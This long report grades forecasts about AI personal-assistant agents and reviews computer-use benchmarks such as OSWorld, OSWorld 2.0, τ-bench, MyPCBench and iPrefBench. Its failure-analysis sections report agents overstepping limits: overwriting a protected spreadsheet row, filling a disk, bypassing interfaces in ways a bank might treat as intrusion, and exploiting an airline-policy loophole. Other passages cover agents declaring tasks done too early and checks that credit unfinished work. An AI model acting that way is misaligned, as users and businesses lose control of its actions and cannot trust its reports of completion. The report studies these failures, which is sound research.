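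If we accept the repaired test, agents passed 60% about three months earlier than the survey predicted, and 65% about a month later than AI 2027 predicted. Both errors are small in time, but the best score was rising by an average of four points a month, so a forecast that was off by three months would be off by about twelve points.

In May 2025 Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that agents were slightly worse at using computers than he had expected by then. He called the lapse temporary, and on OSWorld it was. We can't score his original expectation because nobody had written it down. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, said in the same conversation that he wished they had recorded predictions the year before.

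Betting sites should be a better source, since they keep a record of the odds. The Manifold question on OSWorld mentioned earlier resolved at 70–80%, which agrees with Epoch's corrected figure. To judge the bettors' accuracy, though, we would need the odds from several months before the deadline, because by late December anyone could look up the leading score.

### Revenue and public concern

The AI Digest also asked for predictions of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025, meaning that month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The median prediction was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

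Part of the error came from the starting figure. The organisers gave respondents a total of $4.7 billion, based partly on an OpenAI number from August 2024, but Epoch puts the true total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still more than $11 billion too low.

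By contrast, they overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%. The actual figure was about 0.6%. Epoch suggests that respondents didn't think hard about the question and picked a small round number, which seems likely.

Even the best forecasters underestimated revenue. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, expected about $17 billion and wrote in Planned Obsolescence of having "completely bombed" that question. Cotra also reported overestimating nearly every test score except the one in mathematics, and noted that these errors were the opposite of those forecasters are usually warned about.

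Epoch's analysis quotes Patel's well-known version of that warning, that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict but become useful only as fast as the pessimists predict. Epoch judged that the survey mostly supported Patel, with revenue as a possible counterexample.

OpenAI's revenue growth is weak evidence that personal assistants are far ahead of schedule. According to Toews, the company's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion to $20 billion during 2025, mainly because of ChatGPT, but hardly anyone took up agents that do things on the web that year. People were paying for a chatbot that answered questions and wrote text.

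### Everyday use

Toews had forecast that web agents would go mainstream in 2025, and judged the forecast wrong by an informal test, asking how many people readers knew who regularly used Claude for Chrome or had made Perplexity's Comet their default browser. Toews blamed mainly products that demonstrated well but weren't reliable enough for daily life, and suggested that web agents might go mainstream in 2026 instead. Toews marked five of the ten predictions for 2025 right and five wrong, so the grading was not lenient.

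The suggestion about 2026 looks more accurate than the original forecast. If enough of the people who tried Muse in autumn 2026 keep using it, Toews will have been about a year early.

*AI 2027* made a more modest forecast. It predicted that in mid 2025 companies would advertise computer-use agents as personal assistants that can "order me a burrito on DoorDash" or add up the month's expenses in a spreadsheet. The agents would ask the user to confirm purchases and would "struggle to get widespread usage". AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment, gives all of these predictions a passing grade. As evidence it cites OpenAI's launch page for ChatGPT agent, where an animation shows the agent booking a trip through Expedia.

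The pass is fair, but much of the passage was easy to get right because Operator had been on sale for more than two months when AI 2027 came out in April. Operator already asked for approval before purchases, and its price matched the scenario's line that the best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month. The July critic likewise objected that an early tracker had given AI 2027 "100% accuracy" by counting predictions that were obvious, very general, or true on the day of publication. The forecast of low use deserves more credit, because Toews had predicted the opposite only a few months earlier.

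The AI Futures Project also estimated that progress on AI 2027's measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure is not a reliable guide to assistants, because it averages over computing power, company valuations, coding tests and other measures, some of which moved much faster than others. The authors have also said that the scenario was faster than their median expectation, so they thought a slower outcome more likely.

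Sam Altman was more cautious in January 2025, writing only that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Agents that write software came closest to fulfilling this forecast. By September, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning money at a rate of more than $500 million a year, a figure the AI Futures Project cites in its grading. It is harder to say whether such agents had changed companies' output. The project also cites a randomised trial by METR, a group that tests AI models, in which open-source developers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Altman was writing about companies, so even if his forecast were judged correct, it would be weak evidence about agents that run errands for one person.

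Bill Gates set a more distant deadline in a blog post of 9 November 2023, writing that software was "still pretty dumb" but would "change completely" within five years (Fortune, 2023). The Decoder quoted his prediction that people would stop using different apps for different tasks and would tell their device what they wanted in everyday language. Fortune's reporter loosened the deadline to "less than a decade" in the opening sentence, but Gates's own five years end in November 2028.

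Three of the five years in Gates's forecast have passed. Products such as Gemini Tasks already accept errands in everyday language, so the prediction that people would tell their devices what they want is partly fulfilled. The prediction about apps is much further from coming true, since most people still open separate apps for their bank and airline. Gates didn't say how many people would have to change their habits, so sympathetic and hostile readers could easily disagree in 2028 about whether the forecast came true.

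### Doing someone's taxes

The most detailed forecasts of a whole errand concern tax returns. They came out of the conversation in May 2025 between Patel, Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who also worked at Anthropic. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, reported the two researchers' forecast. By the end of 2026, they thought, you would be able to tell an agent "Go do my taxes". The agent would:

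- search the user's email, Amazon orders and Slack messages;
- write to people for missing invoices, and write again if necessary;
- collect the receipts and decide which were business expenses;
- ask the user about the borderline cases;
- submit Form 1040, the US individual income tax return, to the tax authority.

Patel disagreed with them, forecasting a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could do his small business's taxes, from chasing receipts to filing, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. He gave three reasons for expecting a delay. First, an agent might need to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done the job correctly, which makes training slow. Second, there is no stock of recorded computer use comparable to the huge stock of text that earlier models learned from. Third, ideas that look simple afterwards have taken years to get working. For example,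 two years passed between GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1.

An author of AI 2027, commenting on the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, thought their views barely differed from the essay's. The commenter expected AI to surpass the best human programmers in about early 2028 and supposed that an agent able to do taxes would arrive at roughly the same time, but admitted that the comparison might be too rough. The comparison also assumes that an agent that writes excellent code will be good at tasks such as getting an invoice from a supplier who doesn't answer email.

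OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed "Filling in a Form 1040" among the demonstrations, which might seem to fulfil the forecast four months early.

The job in the demonstration was much smaller, covering one of the five steps listed above. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that the model filled out a draft return from a W-2, the form on which a US employer reports a worker's pay and the tax withheld. A person whose whole income appears on one W-2 has about the simplest return there is, because the employer has already gathered the numbers. A small business owner has to find them in dozens of places and then make decisions such as whether a new laptop was for work.

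It's also hard to know how much such demonstrations have been edited. OpenAI stated in a footnote that the same launch's clips of everyday errands, such as making an appointment at a US driving-licence office, were edited excerpts.

In 2025, Patel said he expected "really cool computer use demos in 2026 and 2027" but not agents that could manage a long, involved project. The Form 1040 demonstration therefore fits his forecast as well as it fits the more optimistic one.

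Douglas and Bricken's forecast has less than four weeks left. No company seems to have shown an agent doing the complete errand, let alone reliably, so the forecast will probably turn out too early. It is difficult to be sure because Americans will start filing their tax returns for 2026 only in early 2027, so the first large-scale trial of the newest agents on real taxes will take place after the deadline.

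### Parties, weddings and a decade of agents

Cotra's forecasts about a child's party and a wedding also have a deadline of 31 December. The party needs a piñata, food that every guest can eat, and a time that suits the guests of honour. For the wedding, an AI also has to find a venue, negotiate with caterers and photographers, keep a seating plan and schedule the toasts. An automatic summary of Cotra's post on the Effective Altruism Forum described the party as "complex personal logistics", a much broader category that would cover nearly everything an assistant might do.

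Because Cotra gave probabilities, we can score the forecasts more finely than "right" or "wrong". A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

If AI can organise neither event by the end of the year, the 80% forecast for the party scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, the 20% forecast for the wedding scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, and the average is 0.34. A forecast of 50% for both would score 0.25, which is better. If AI can organise the party but not the wedding, Cotra's average is only 0.04. The grade therefore depends almost entirely on whether AI can organise the party, which Cotra still found unclear in August. Cotra had foreseen some of this difficulty and planned to rely on the judgement of friends who understand what current AI can do when a task was too expensive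 to test.

By the same measure, Patel's 50% forecast on taxes will score 0.25 whatever happens. The forecast is still useful for planning, but its score can't show how well Patel forecasts.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has predicted a longer wait than the other well-known forecasters. He has spoken of a "decade of agents" in response to people who promised a year of them. Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with him on 17 October 2025 under the title *AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy based his estimate more on experience than on calculation. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's paraphrase in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he had watched predictions in the field for 15 years, averaged them out, and felt that the answer was about ten years.

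Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought a decade "seems like an eternity" for agents, and that people could quickly solve the remaining problems with computer use if they put in the work. Mowshowitz suggested that the two might differ because Karpathy would not call something an agent unless it was close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. If so, assistants could be widely used to book dinners by 2028 without contradicting Karpathy's forecast. The forecast can't be checked until about 2035, and doing so will require deciding what it meant.

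### The forecasts by milestone

The 17 entries in the table below are a small sample, and they are not independent. Four come from AI 2027 or one of its authors, and three come from a single survey, whose results the AI Futures Project helped to analyse. Cotra appears twice and also answered the survey. The AI Digest recruited the survey's respondents mostly through X and its own newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly, so they were hardly typical of the public or even of people who work with computers. The other forecasters are in the table because they are prominent enough for others to have repeated their forecasts. Nearly all of them work in AI, invest in it or write about it. None runs an airline's booking system or a bank's fraud department, although people in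 those jobs will influence when assistants work.

The sample also can't show how accurate the most important forecasts are, those of dependable completion, because all six are still open. None of the forecasters specified how often an assistant would have to succeed.

| Milestone | Forecast | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | AI 2027, April 2025: companies advertise computer-use agents as personal assistants | Mid 2025 | ChatGPT agent launched in July 2025 | Right |
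| Demonstration | Patel, June 2025: impressive computer-use demonstrations | 2026 and 2027 | Form 1040 and others, September 2026 | Right so far |
| Test score | AI Digest survey, from December 2024: 60% on OSWorld | End of 2025 | 72.6% | Too late |
| Test score | AI 2027: 65% on OSWorld | End of August 2025 | 70% on 3 October, on the repaired test | Too early, by about a month |
| Test score | Forum critic, July 2025: 65% would take about six months from April | October 2025 | As above | Right, on the repaired test |
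| Dependable completion | Douglas and Bricken, May 2025: taxes from inbox to filing | End of 2026 | Only a draft from a W-2 | Open, probably too early |
| Dependable completion | Cotra, January 2026: a child's party, 80% likely | End of 2026 | Unclear in August | Open |
| Dependable completion | Cotra, January 2026: a wedding for 100, 20% likely | End of 2026 | Clearly far off in August | Open, probably right to doubt it |
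| Dependable completion | An AI 2027 author, mid-2025: taxes from start to finish | About early 2028 | – | Open |
| Dependable completion | Patel, June 2025: small-business taxes, 50% likely | 2028 | – | Open |
| Dependable completion | Karpathy, October 2025: about a decade | About 2035 | – | Open |
| Regular use | Toews, end of 2024: web agents go mainstream | 2025 | Few regular users | Too early |
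| Regular use | AI 2027: assistants struggle to win wide use | Mid 2025 | Few regular users | Right |
| Regular use | Gates, November 2023: people tell a device what they want instead of using separate apps | November 2028 | Free assistants in 190 markets, but apps remain | Open |
| Wider effects | Altman, January 2025: agents may join the workforce | 2025 | Coding agents sold well; effect on output disputed | Right for coding at most |
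| Wider effects | AI Digest survey: $16 billion in combined annualised revenue | December 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too late |
| Wider effects | AI Digest survey: 2% of Americans name technology as the top problem | End of 2025 | About 0.6% | Too early |

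## How fast have scores on computer-use tests risen?

Test scores have the best-dated record of the four milestones because researchers have used the same test of computer-use agents, OSWorld, since April 2024. At launch, the best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%, according to systems-analysis.ru. By August 2026, the best model working alone completed 86%. By then, XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, which made OSWorld, had released a much harder successor, on which a leading model completed about a fifth of the tasks.

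### How OSWorld works

Each OSWorld task gives the agent a written instruction and a real Ubuntu Linux desktop running on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). For example, the agent might find a picture open in GIMP, a free image editor, and an instruction to turn the background green. It looks at the screen and responds with mouse and keyboard commands written in Python. When it stops, a script checks the final state of the machine and passes or fails the whole task, whatever route the agent took. The OSWorld score is the percentage of tasks the agent fully completes.

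*OSWorld* (2024) introduced 369 tasks, but most testers use 361 because the other eight need Google Drive. About 8% of the tasks can't be done with the software, and the agent passes those by saying so.

The tasks are short. Epoch AI reviewed the test and put the median at six clicks, keystrokes or text entries per task, and people in the original trial took a median of two minutes. About a third of the tasks involve more than one application. Moving the dinner with Ana would be like doing several OSWorld tasks in a row, where later tasks depend on earlier ones.

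The human score of 72% is a useful reference point, but it isn't the highest score possible. The testers were college students, and some were probably learning programs like GIMP as they went. Epoch assumes their failures came from some mixture of unclear instructions, low motivation and broken tasks. The test also measures more than skill at using on-screen menus and buttons. Epoch found that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks entirely in a terminal, a window for typed commands, and could replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%.

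### The record from 2024 to 2026

XLANG Lab published a repaired version of OSWorld on 28 July 2025, in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified*. It had changed most of the instructions and checking scripts, and changed about another 10% of the instructions over the following months. People often call both versions OSWorld.

The results below for the repaired version come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the lab's list of verified results. "Model alone" means the model used only the screen, mouse and keyboard, and made one attempt at each task. The other systems on the repaired test could also run code.

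| Date | Version | System | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Original | Best agent at launch | 12.2% | −1.97 |
| December 2024 | Original | Best agent at the time | 24.5% | −1.13 |
| July 2025 | Repaired | Claude Sonnet 4, model alone | 43.9% | −0.25 |
| August 2025 | Repaired | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | 0.44 |
| December 2025 | Repaired | Simular's Agent S3, best of ten attempts | 72.6% | 0.97 |
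| July 2026 | Repaired | Intelligence Indeed's agent | 90.2% | 2.22 |
| August 2026 | Repaired | Claude Fable 5, model alone | 86.0% | 1.82 |

CoACT-1, a system from Salesforce and two US universities, passed 60% on 4 August 2025. The AI Digest survey's median forecast was 60% for the end of that year, so it was nearly five months too late. Counting from Claude Sonnet 4.5's score in September would make the error only three months.

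The conditions of a run can affect the score as much as the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps per task, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Simular's system averaged 66.0% when it made a single attempt at each task instead of choosing from ten. Making ten attempts works on virtual machines because each attempt can start from a fresh copy, but an assistant that did this when booking a real restaurant might make duplicate bookings.

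By the middle of 2026, the leading models' scores were too close together for the test to rank them. The makers' own figures, collected by R&D World (2026), were 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 85.0% for Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. With 361 tasks, a score of 85% has a margin of error of nearly four points either way from chance alone, so the three Claude models are effectively tied.

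### Measuring the rise in log-odds

Percentage points are a poor measure of progress near the ends of the scale. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 89% to 99% are both ten points, but the first removes a fifth of an agent's failures and the second removes ten out of every eleven. Log-odds allow for this. If p is the share of tasks that an agent completes, then

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p / (1 − p) is the number of successes for each failure and ln is the natural logarithm. The result is zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. For the best scores at the start and end of 2025, and for the survey's forecast, it gives:

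- 24.5%: ln(0.245 / 0.755) = −1.13
- 72.6%: ln(0.726 / 0.274) = 0.97
- 60%: ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41

The best score therefore rose by about 2.1 in a year, which means agents went from one success to eight for every three failures. The forecast implied a rise of about 1.5, again almost three quarters of the actual rise.

The figure of 2.1 is approximate. About 0.3 of it came from letting Simular's system choose among ten attempts. Repairing the test could have raised or lowered the figure by a similar amount, judging by how the older Claude model and Operator scored on the original and repaired versions.

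A cleaner comparison uses only the repaired version and models working alone. The best of these scored 43.9% in late July 2025 and 86.0% on 1 August 2026, also a rise of about 2.1 in log-odds. The two periods overlap, so the results aren't independent evidence, but roughly 2 a year is a fair summary of progress on short desktop tasks since the end of 2024. Progress was slower before that, with a rise of about 0.8 in the first eight months.

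A high score can still leave a lot of work. On the same scale, going from 90% to 99% takes a rise of 2.4, more than agents achieved in all of 2025.

### A test with longer jobs

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaced the old test's short tasks with 108 complete workflows. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the old tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per workflow, compared with about 30 per task on the old test.

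In one workflow the agent has to file an expenses claim. It reads the company's rules, finds receipts in an email account, matches them to bank transactions and looks up the employee's details in an earlier report. While it is working, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. The records also conflict on one point, which only the user can settle.

To make such tasks repeatable, the lab built its own copies of 31 web services, including email, a bank and a team chat. The lab can also send the agent messages at set moments during a run. A user simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts. The lab checks an average of 27 requirements per task.

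Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. On the new test it did better than any other model the lab tried, but its strict completion rate was 20.6% and its partial score was 54.8%. That completion rate is about 3.0 lower in log-odds than its score on the old test. GPT-5.5 had a strict completion rate of 13.0% and a partial score of 49.5%. Both models usually got about halfway through a job. A later section discusses why they so seldom finished.

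GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Opus 4.8's best run cost about $72 per task, or very roughly $45 for each hour the work would take a person, and most of the money was spent on tasks it failed to complete.

Only some of the test's tasks resemble personal errands. More than 40% come from research, education and creative production, including editing video and rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing. Only ten tasks change while the agent is working, and only six require it to ask the user something. An assistant might therefore be much better or worse at rearranging dinners than its overall score suggests.

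### Where the agents went wrong

The agents could generally click the right button and write working code, but XLANG Lab's analysis found that they had trouble keeping track of the job. In a purchasing task, a chat message overrode an earlier rule while the agent was reading another request, and a later correction changed the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 edited the underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a colleague's approval of one purchase. An assistant planning the dinner with Ana could fail in the same way if it settled on Tuesday and then missed a guest's message saying that Tuesday no longer suited them.

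Some of the weaker agents guessed when they should have asked. In a student visa task, they submitted an application without the required financial evidence instead of asking the simulated user for it. In the expenses task, agents read the rules and compared the bank charges correctly, then submitted the claim without checking it, so wrong entries and missing documents went through. Every model the lab analysed spent less than 7% of its effort recovering from or repairing mistakes.

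People and agents also found different things difficult. Among tasks that a person could finish in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents, which the lab defined as an average partial score above 0.7. One booking site had an advertisement that drifted across the page, which would hardly be a problem for a person. The agent found the close button in a screenshot, but the advertisement had moved by the time the agent clicked.

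In other tasks the agents continued when they should have stopped. One agent detected that the computer had about 398 MB of free space but still downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk. Across 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the tasks, for example by extracting data from inside a web application. This may save time on a test, but a bank or an airline could reasonably treat it as an intrusion.

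The lab looked at models from the first half of 2026, and developers have since worked on the same weaknesses. OpenAI, for instance, said in September that GPT-6 Astra can take in new requirements without losing track of the original request, which earlier models sometimes failed to do.

### Results since June 2026

Scores on the new test rose within months, but model makers have run it under such different conditions that the increase is hard to measure. Steel.dev, a site that tracks test results, notes the conditions of each run. The table below combines its notes with the list kept by Snorkel AI, a company that helped build the test, and with the model makers' own pages.

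| Model | Strict | Partial | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release, XLANG Lab's run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI's run |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI's run |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Second entry on Snorkel AI's list |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | August release, Meta's run |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release, with tasks and grading that Anthropic modified |
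| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | August release, offline tasks only |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 79.5% | Version 2.1, offline tasks only |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 83.5% | Version 2.1, offline tasks only |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 89.3% | Version 2.1, offline tasks only |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the highest partial score, 89.3% for Fable 5.2, along with 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. These results share a version and a set of tasks, so they can reasonably be compared. The gap of almost 35 points between Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.8, which scored 54.8%, overstates how much agents have improved since June, because some of it comes from changes in the test or in how companies ran it. GPT-6 Astra scored seven points higher on version 2.1 than on the August release, although it was the same model.

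Fable 5.1's 77.9% can't be compared directly with results from the official settings, such as Opus 4.8's, because Anthropic changed both the tasks and the grading for that run. OpenAI's and Google's figures for the August release cover only the offline tasks, which need no internet access, so they aren't comparable with scores on all 108 tasks.

Strict completion matters more for forecasting finished errands, but there is less evidence on it. The best rate has risen from 20.6% to between 31% and 44% in less than half a year, an increase of 0.6 to 1.1 in log-odds. The range is wide mainly because Snorkel AI lists two results for Opus 5 at maximum effort. It also lists two for every other effort setting, which suggests two complete rounds of testing, perhaps on different releases. Chance adds more uncertainty because there are only 108 tasks. A strict score of 40% has a margin of about nine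 points either way, so the order of Fable 5.1's 41.7% and the higher figure for Opus 5 could easily reverse in another run.

OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better computer use. The model leads Snorkel AI's list for a different test, Agents' Last Exam 1.1, which sets long professional jobs that agents can do through the screen, with code or through connectors. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 47.5% of them and Fable 5.2 passed 46.9%. OpenAI had reported a higher score, 59.3%, for the older GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, without giving a version number. The difference is more likely due to a change in the test than to the newer model being worse.

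### An agent with connectors

Scores on tests of agents that use connectors have risen at very different speeds. In τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues at the company Sierra published in June 2024, the agent works as a customer-service representative for a shop or an airline. It talks to a customer played by another AI model, follows the business's written policy, and changes orders or bookings through programmed functions. A script then compares the business's database with the correct result. A personal assistant would act for the customer instead, but the work of changing a booking under somebody else's rules is similar.

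GPT-4o completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks in that first paper. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 had reached 81.4% and 59.6%. Both scores rose by about 1.0 in log-odds over eleven months, roughly half the rate on OSWorld.

Scores rose much faster on the next version of the test. Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025, with telephone-support tasks in which the customer also has to do things, such as switching off aeroplane mode. No model in the paper completed more than 49% of them. Two months later OpenAI reported 96.7% for GPT-5, a gain of about 3.4 in log-odds. The tasks combine a limited number of faults, and the agent had a troubleshooting guide. A model that could follow the guide carefully could probably do nearly all of them, which would explain the jump. Real errands are more varied, so a forecaster shouldn't expect the same jump there.

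AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, is a more recent example. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%. In Anthropic's November comparison, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%.

### Errors in the scoring

A script that checks an agent's work can reject correct work or accept bad work. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks, which it considers a normal rate for tests of AI. One task asks for hire cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of the next month. The script also requires a noon pick-up, which the instruction never mentions, so an agent that does what the user asked can fail. In another task, the user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The script checks only that the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that makes the sheet too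 small to read will pass.

About 10% of the tasks also depend on live websites. A scoring script that looks for a hotel price at an exact place in a TripAdvisor page stops working when TripAdvisor redesigns the page, and every agent fails the task.

The most striking error was in τ-bench. Some of its airline customers ask for things that the policy forbids, and the correct response leaves the database unchanged. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues showed in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks, slightly more than GPT-4o had passed.

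Agents can also find solutions that a test's makers didn't think of. In one τ²-bench task, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy doesn't allow. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the ticket to a higher cabin, which the policy did allow, and then changed the flight. The test counted this as a failure. Many customers would have been pleased with the solution, but an airline might see it as a loophole to close.

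XLANG Lab took more care with OSWorld 2.0. Two people worked through each task from start to finish, and the lab studied agents' runs for ways to earn credit without completing the task. For example, if a task asked for the shortest walking route and the script checked only the places along the way, an agent could pass with driving directions. Even so, the lab released a revised version about six weeks after the first.

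These errors matter most when scores are high. If faults in the scripts make a tenth of OSWorld's tasks impossible to pass, an agent that scores 86% has completed about 96% of the tasks that can be passed, and its log-odds on those are 3.1 rather than 1.8. At a score of 24.5%, the same fault rate would have changed the log-odds by only about 0.1. If the scripts are mostly too lenient, the agent completes fewer tasks than its score suggests. OSWorld was therefore a fairly good guide to progress while agents failed most of its tasks, but we can't use it to tell whether an agent completes 95% of such tasks or 99%.

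## How well do agents act on one person's own data?

A personal assistant has years of somebody's email, payments and messages to work with, and the user's request leaves out most of the details. OSWorld tasks instead start on a nearly empty desktop, with most of what the agent needs to know in the instruction. In 2026, several research groups built tests of the personal assistant's job. The best agents fully completed between about a third and 62% of the tasks, depending on the test. In one test, agents carried out most of the required operations but still failed more than half the tasks, usually because they booked or bought something other than what the user wanted.

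### One person's whole computer

Jang and colleagues built MyPCBench, a simulated desktop belonging to Michael Scott, the regional manager of a paper company in the American sitcom *The Office*. Michael is already logged in to 17 web apps, including email, a calendar, and copies of WhatsApp, Amazon, Delta and Chase bank. The agent receives his name, his email address and a list of the apps, and has to find everything else, including who his friends are and where he likes to eat. The researchers also planted contradictions in the records to see whether an agent would check more than one source before acting.

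One of the simpler tasks begins: "Zelle Pam a hundred bucks. She covered me last weekend." (Zelle is a US service for sending money between bank accounts.) Michael also wants the agent to check that Pam Beesly is among the contacts in the chat app, and to put a memo on the payment. A successful run would look roughly like this:

1. open the chat app and find Pam Beesly in the contacts;
2. open the bank's website and go to the page for Zelle payments;
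3. choose Pam, enter $100 and write a memo;
4. send the money and check that the payment went through;
5. declare the task done.

Afterwards, a small Gemini model acts as judge and checks the agent's actions and screenshots against a list of requirements, 6.5 per task on average.

Tasks that involved more apps were harder. Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 66% of the tasks in a single app but only 36% of those spanning seven or more. That was eight of 22 tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed one. With so few tasks, Opus's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 57%. Opus did manage some very long tasks, such as planning the Dundies, the sitcom's office awards, where it took 99 steps across ten apps and met all nine requirements.

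Agents mostly failed by stopping too soon. Jang and colleagues sorted the failed requirements by cause and counted 354 cases in which the agent declared the task done too early and 323 in which it never opened an app it needed. The agent made up a fact about Michael in only 31 cases. In one run, GPT-5.5 visited nine apps but never opened the restaurant site where it was supposed to reserve a table. An assistant with the same fault might update the user's calendar for the dinner with Ana and message all the guests but never change the booking.

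Some of the failures would not have bothered a real user. The Claude models sometimes read an app's data with typed commands instead of opening its pages. One agent looked up three work projects this way and lost credit because it never opened them on the screen.

Opus completed nine of the 11 tasks that required working out one of Michael's habits, such as what he usually tips on food delivery, and seven of the 13 that only required looking up a single fact. With so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance, but a strong model can evidently work out a preference from someone's records when the request is about that preference.

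Later scores are only slightly higher. Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official list from mid-July, lists Claude Opus 4.8 first, with 62.0% in a run that allowed 200 steps instead of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.4%. Opus 4.8 completed only seven more tasks than Opus 4.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The list also gives the old models higher scores than the original paper did. Opus 4.6 rose from 55.4% to 58.2%, and GPT-5.5 rose from 29.3% to 45.1%. The researchers may have regraded Opus 4.6's old runs, since its average number of steps is unchanged. GPT-5.5's score rose by almost 16 points without any change to the model, which is more than the ten points that now separate it from GPT-5.6 Sol.

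### When to infer and when to ask

When a request leaves out details, an assistant can find some of them in the user's records, but only the user can supply the rest. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell which details are which. It has 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The agent starts each task with a log of 3,051 past actions by a fictional user, Jordan Avery.

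Every request leaves something out, and the researchers labelled each missing detail as inferable if the log contains clear evidence for it, or ask-only if it doesn't. In "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the restaurant is inferable, because Avery has booked it many times. The time and the number of people are ask-only, because they depend on the occasion. Another AI model plays Avery and answers the agent's questions, but doesn't volunteer anything.

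Ning and colleagues, who work at Ohio State University and Apple, score an agent's questions with two fractions, each added up over all the tasks:

recall = (ask-only details the agent asked about) / (all ask-only details)

precision = (ask-only details the agent asked about) / (all requests for information the agent made)

Suppose the agent asks Avery what time to book and which restaurant is the usual one, but not how many people are coming. It has asked about one of the two ask-only details, so its recall is 1/2. Only one of its two questions was necessary, so its precision is also 1/2. If it asks about the time again, its precision drops to 1/3. An agent that asks about everything has perfect recall but poor precision, and it saves its user little work.

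Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven models. It carried out 91.6% of the required operations, such as making a reservation, but completed only 47.7% of the tasks in full. It got 76.3% of the inferable choices right and 51.3% of the ask-only ones. Its recall was 44.2% and its precision was 65.8%. It sent Avery 46 messages, although 76 tasks had at least one ask-only detail. Gemini 3.7 Flash sent 11 messages and had a recall of 10.6%.

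Agents sometimes guessed correctly without asking. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, asked about only 15.9% of the ask-only details but got 39.3% of the ask-only choices right. The researchers averaged the two figures differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers went through the failed runs of Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8-27B by hand. In 89% of Sonnet 5's failures, the agent had got at least one choice about the user wrong or missed it altogether. They found four kinds of error:

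- **Accepting a default.** Avery wanted a round trip for "a few days coming up", and the agent booked the dates that the app had already filled in.
- **Guessing.** Avery needed a ride with friends. The agent assumed a group of no more than four and booked a car that was too small for the five of them.
- **Missing a preference.** Avery chooses a type of seat for every restaurant booking, and at Japanese pubs it is usually the bar. The agent booked one without choosing a seat.
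- **Misreading a preference.** Avery asked it to record "my usual morning workout". The agent started a run, but Avery had switched to cycling in the past month.

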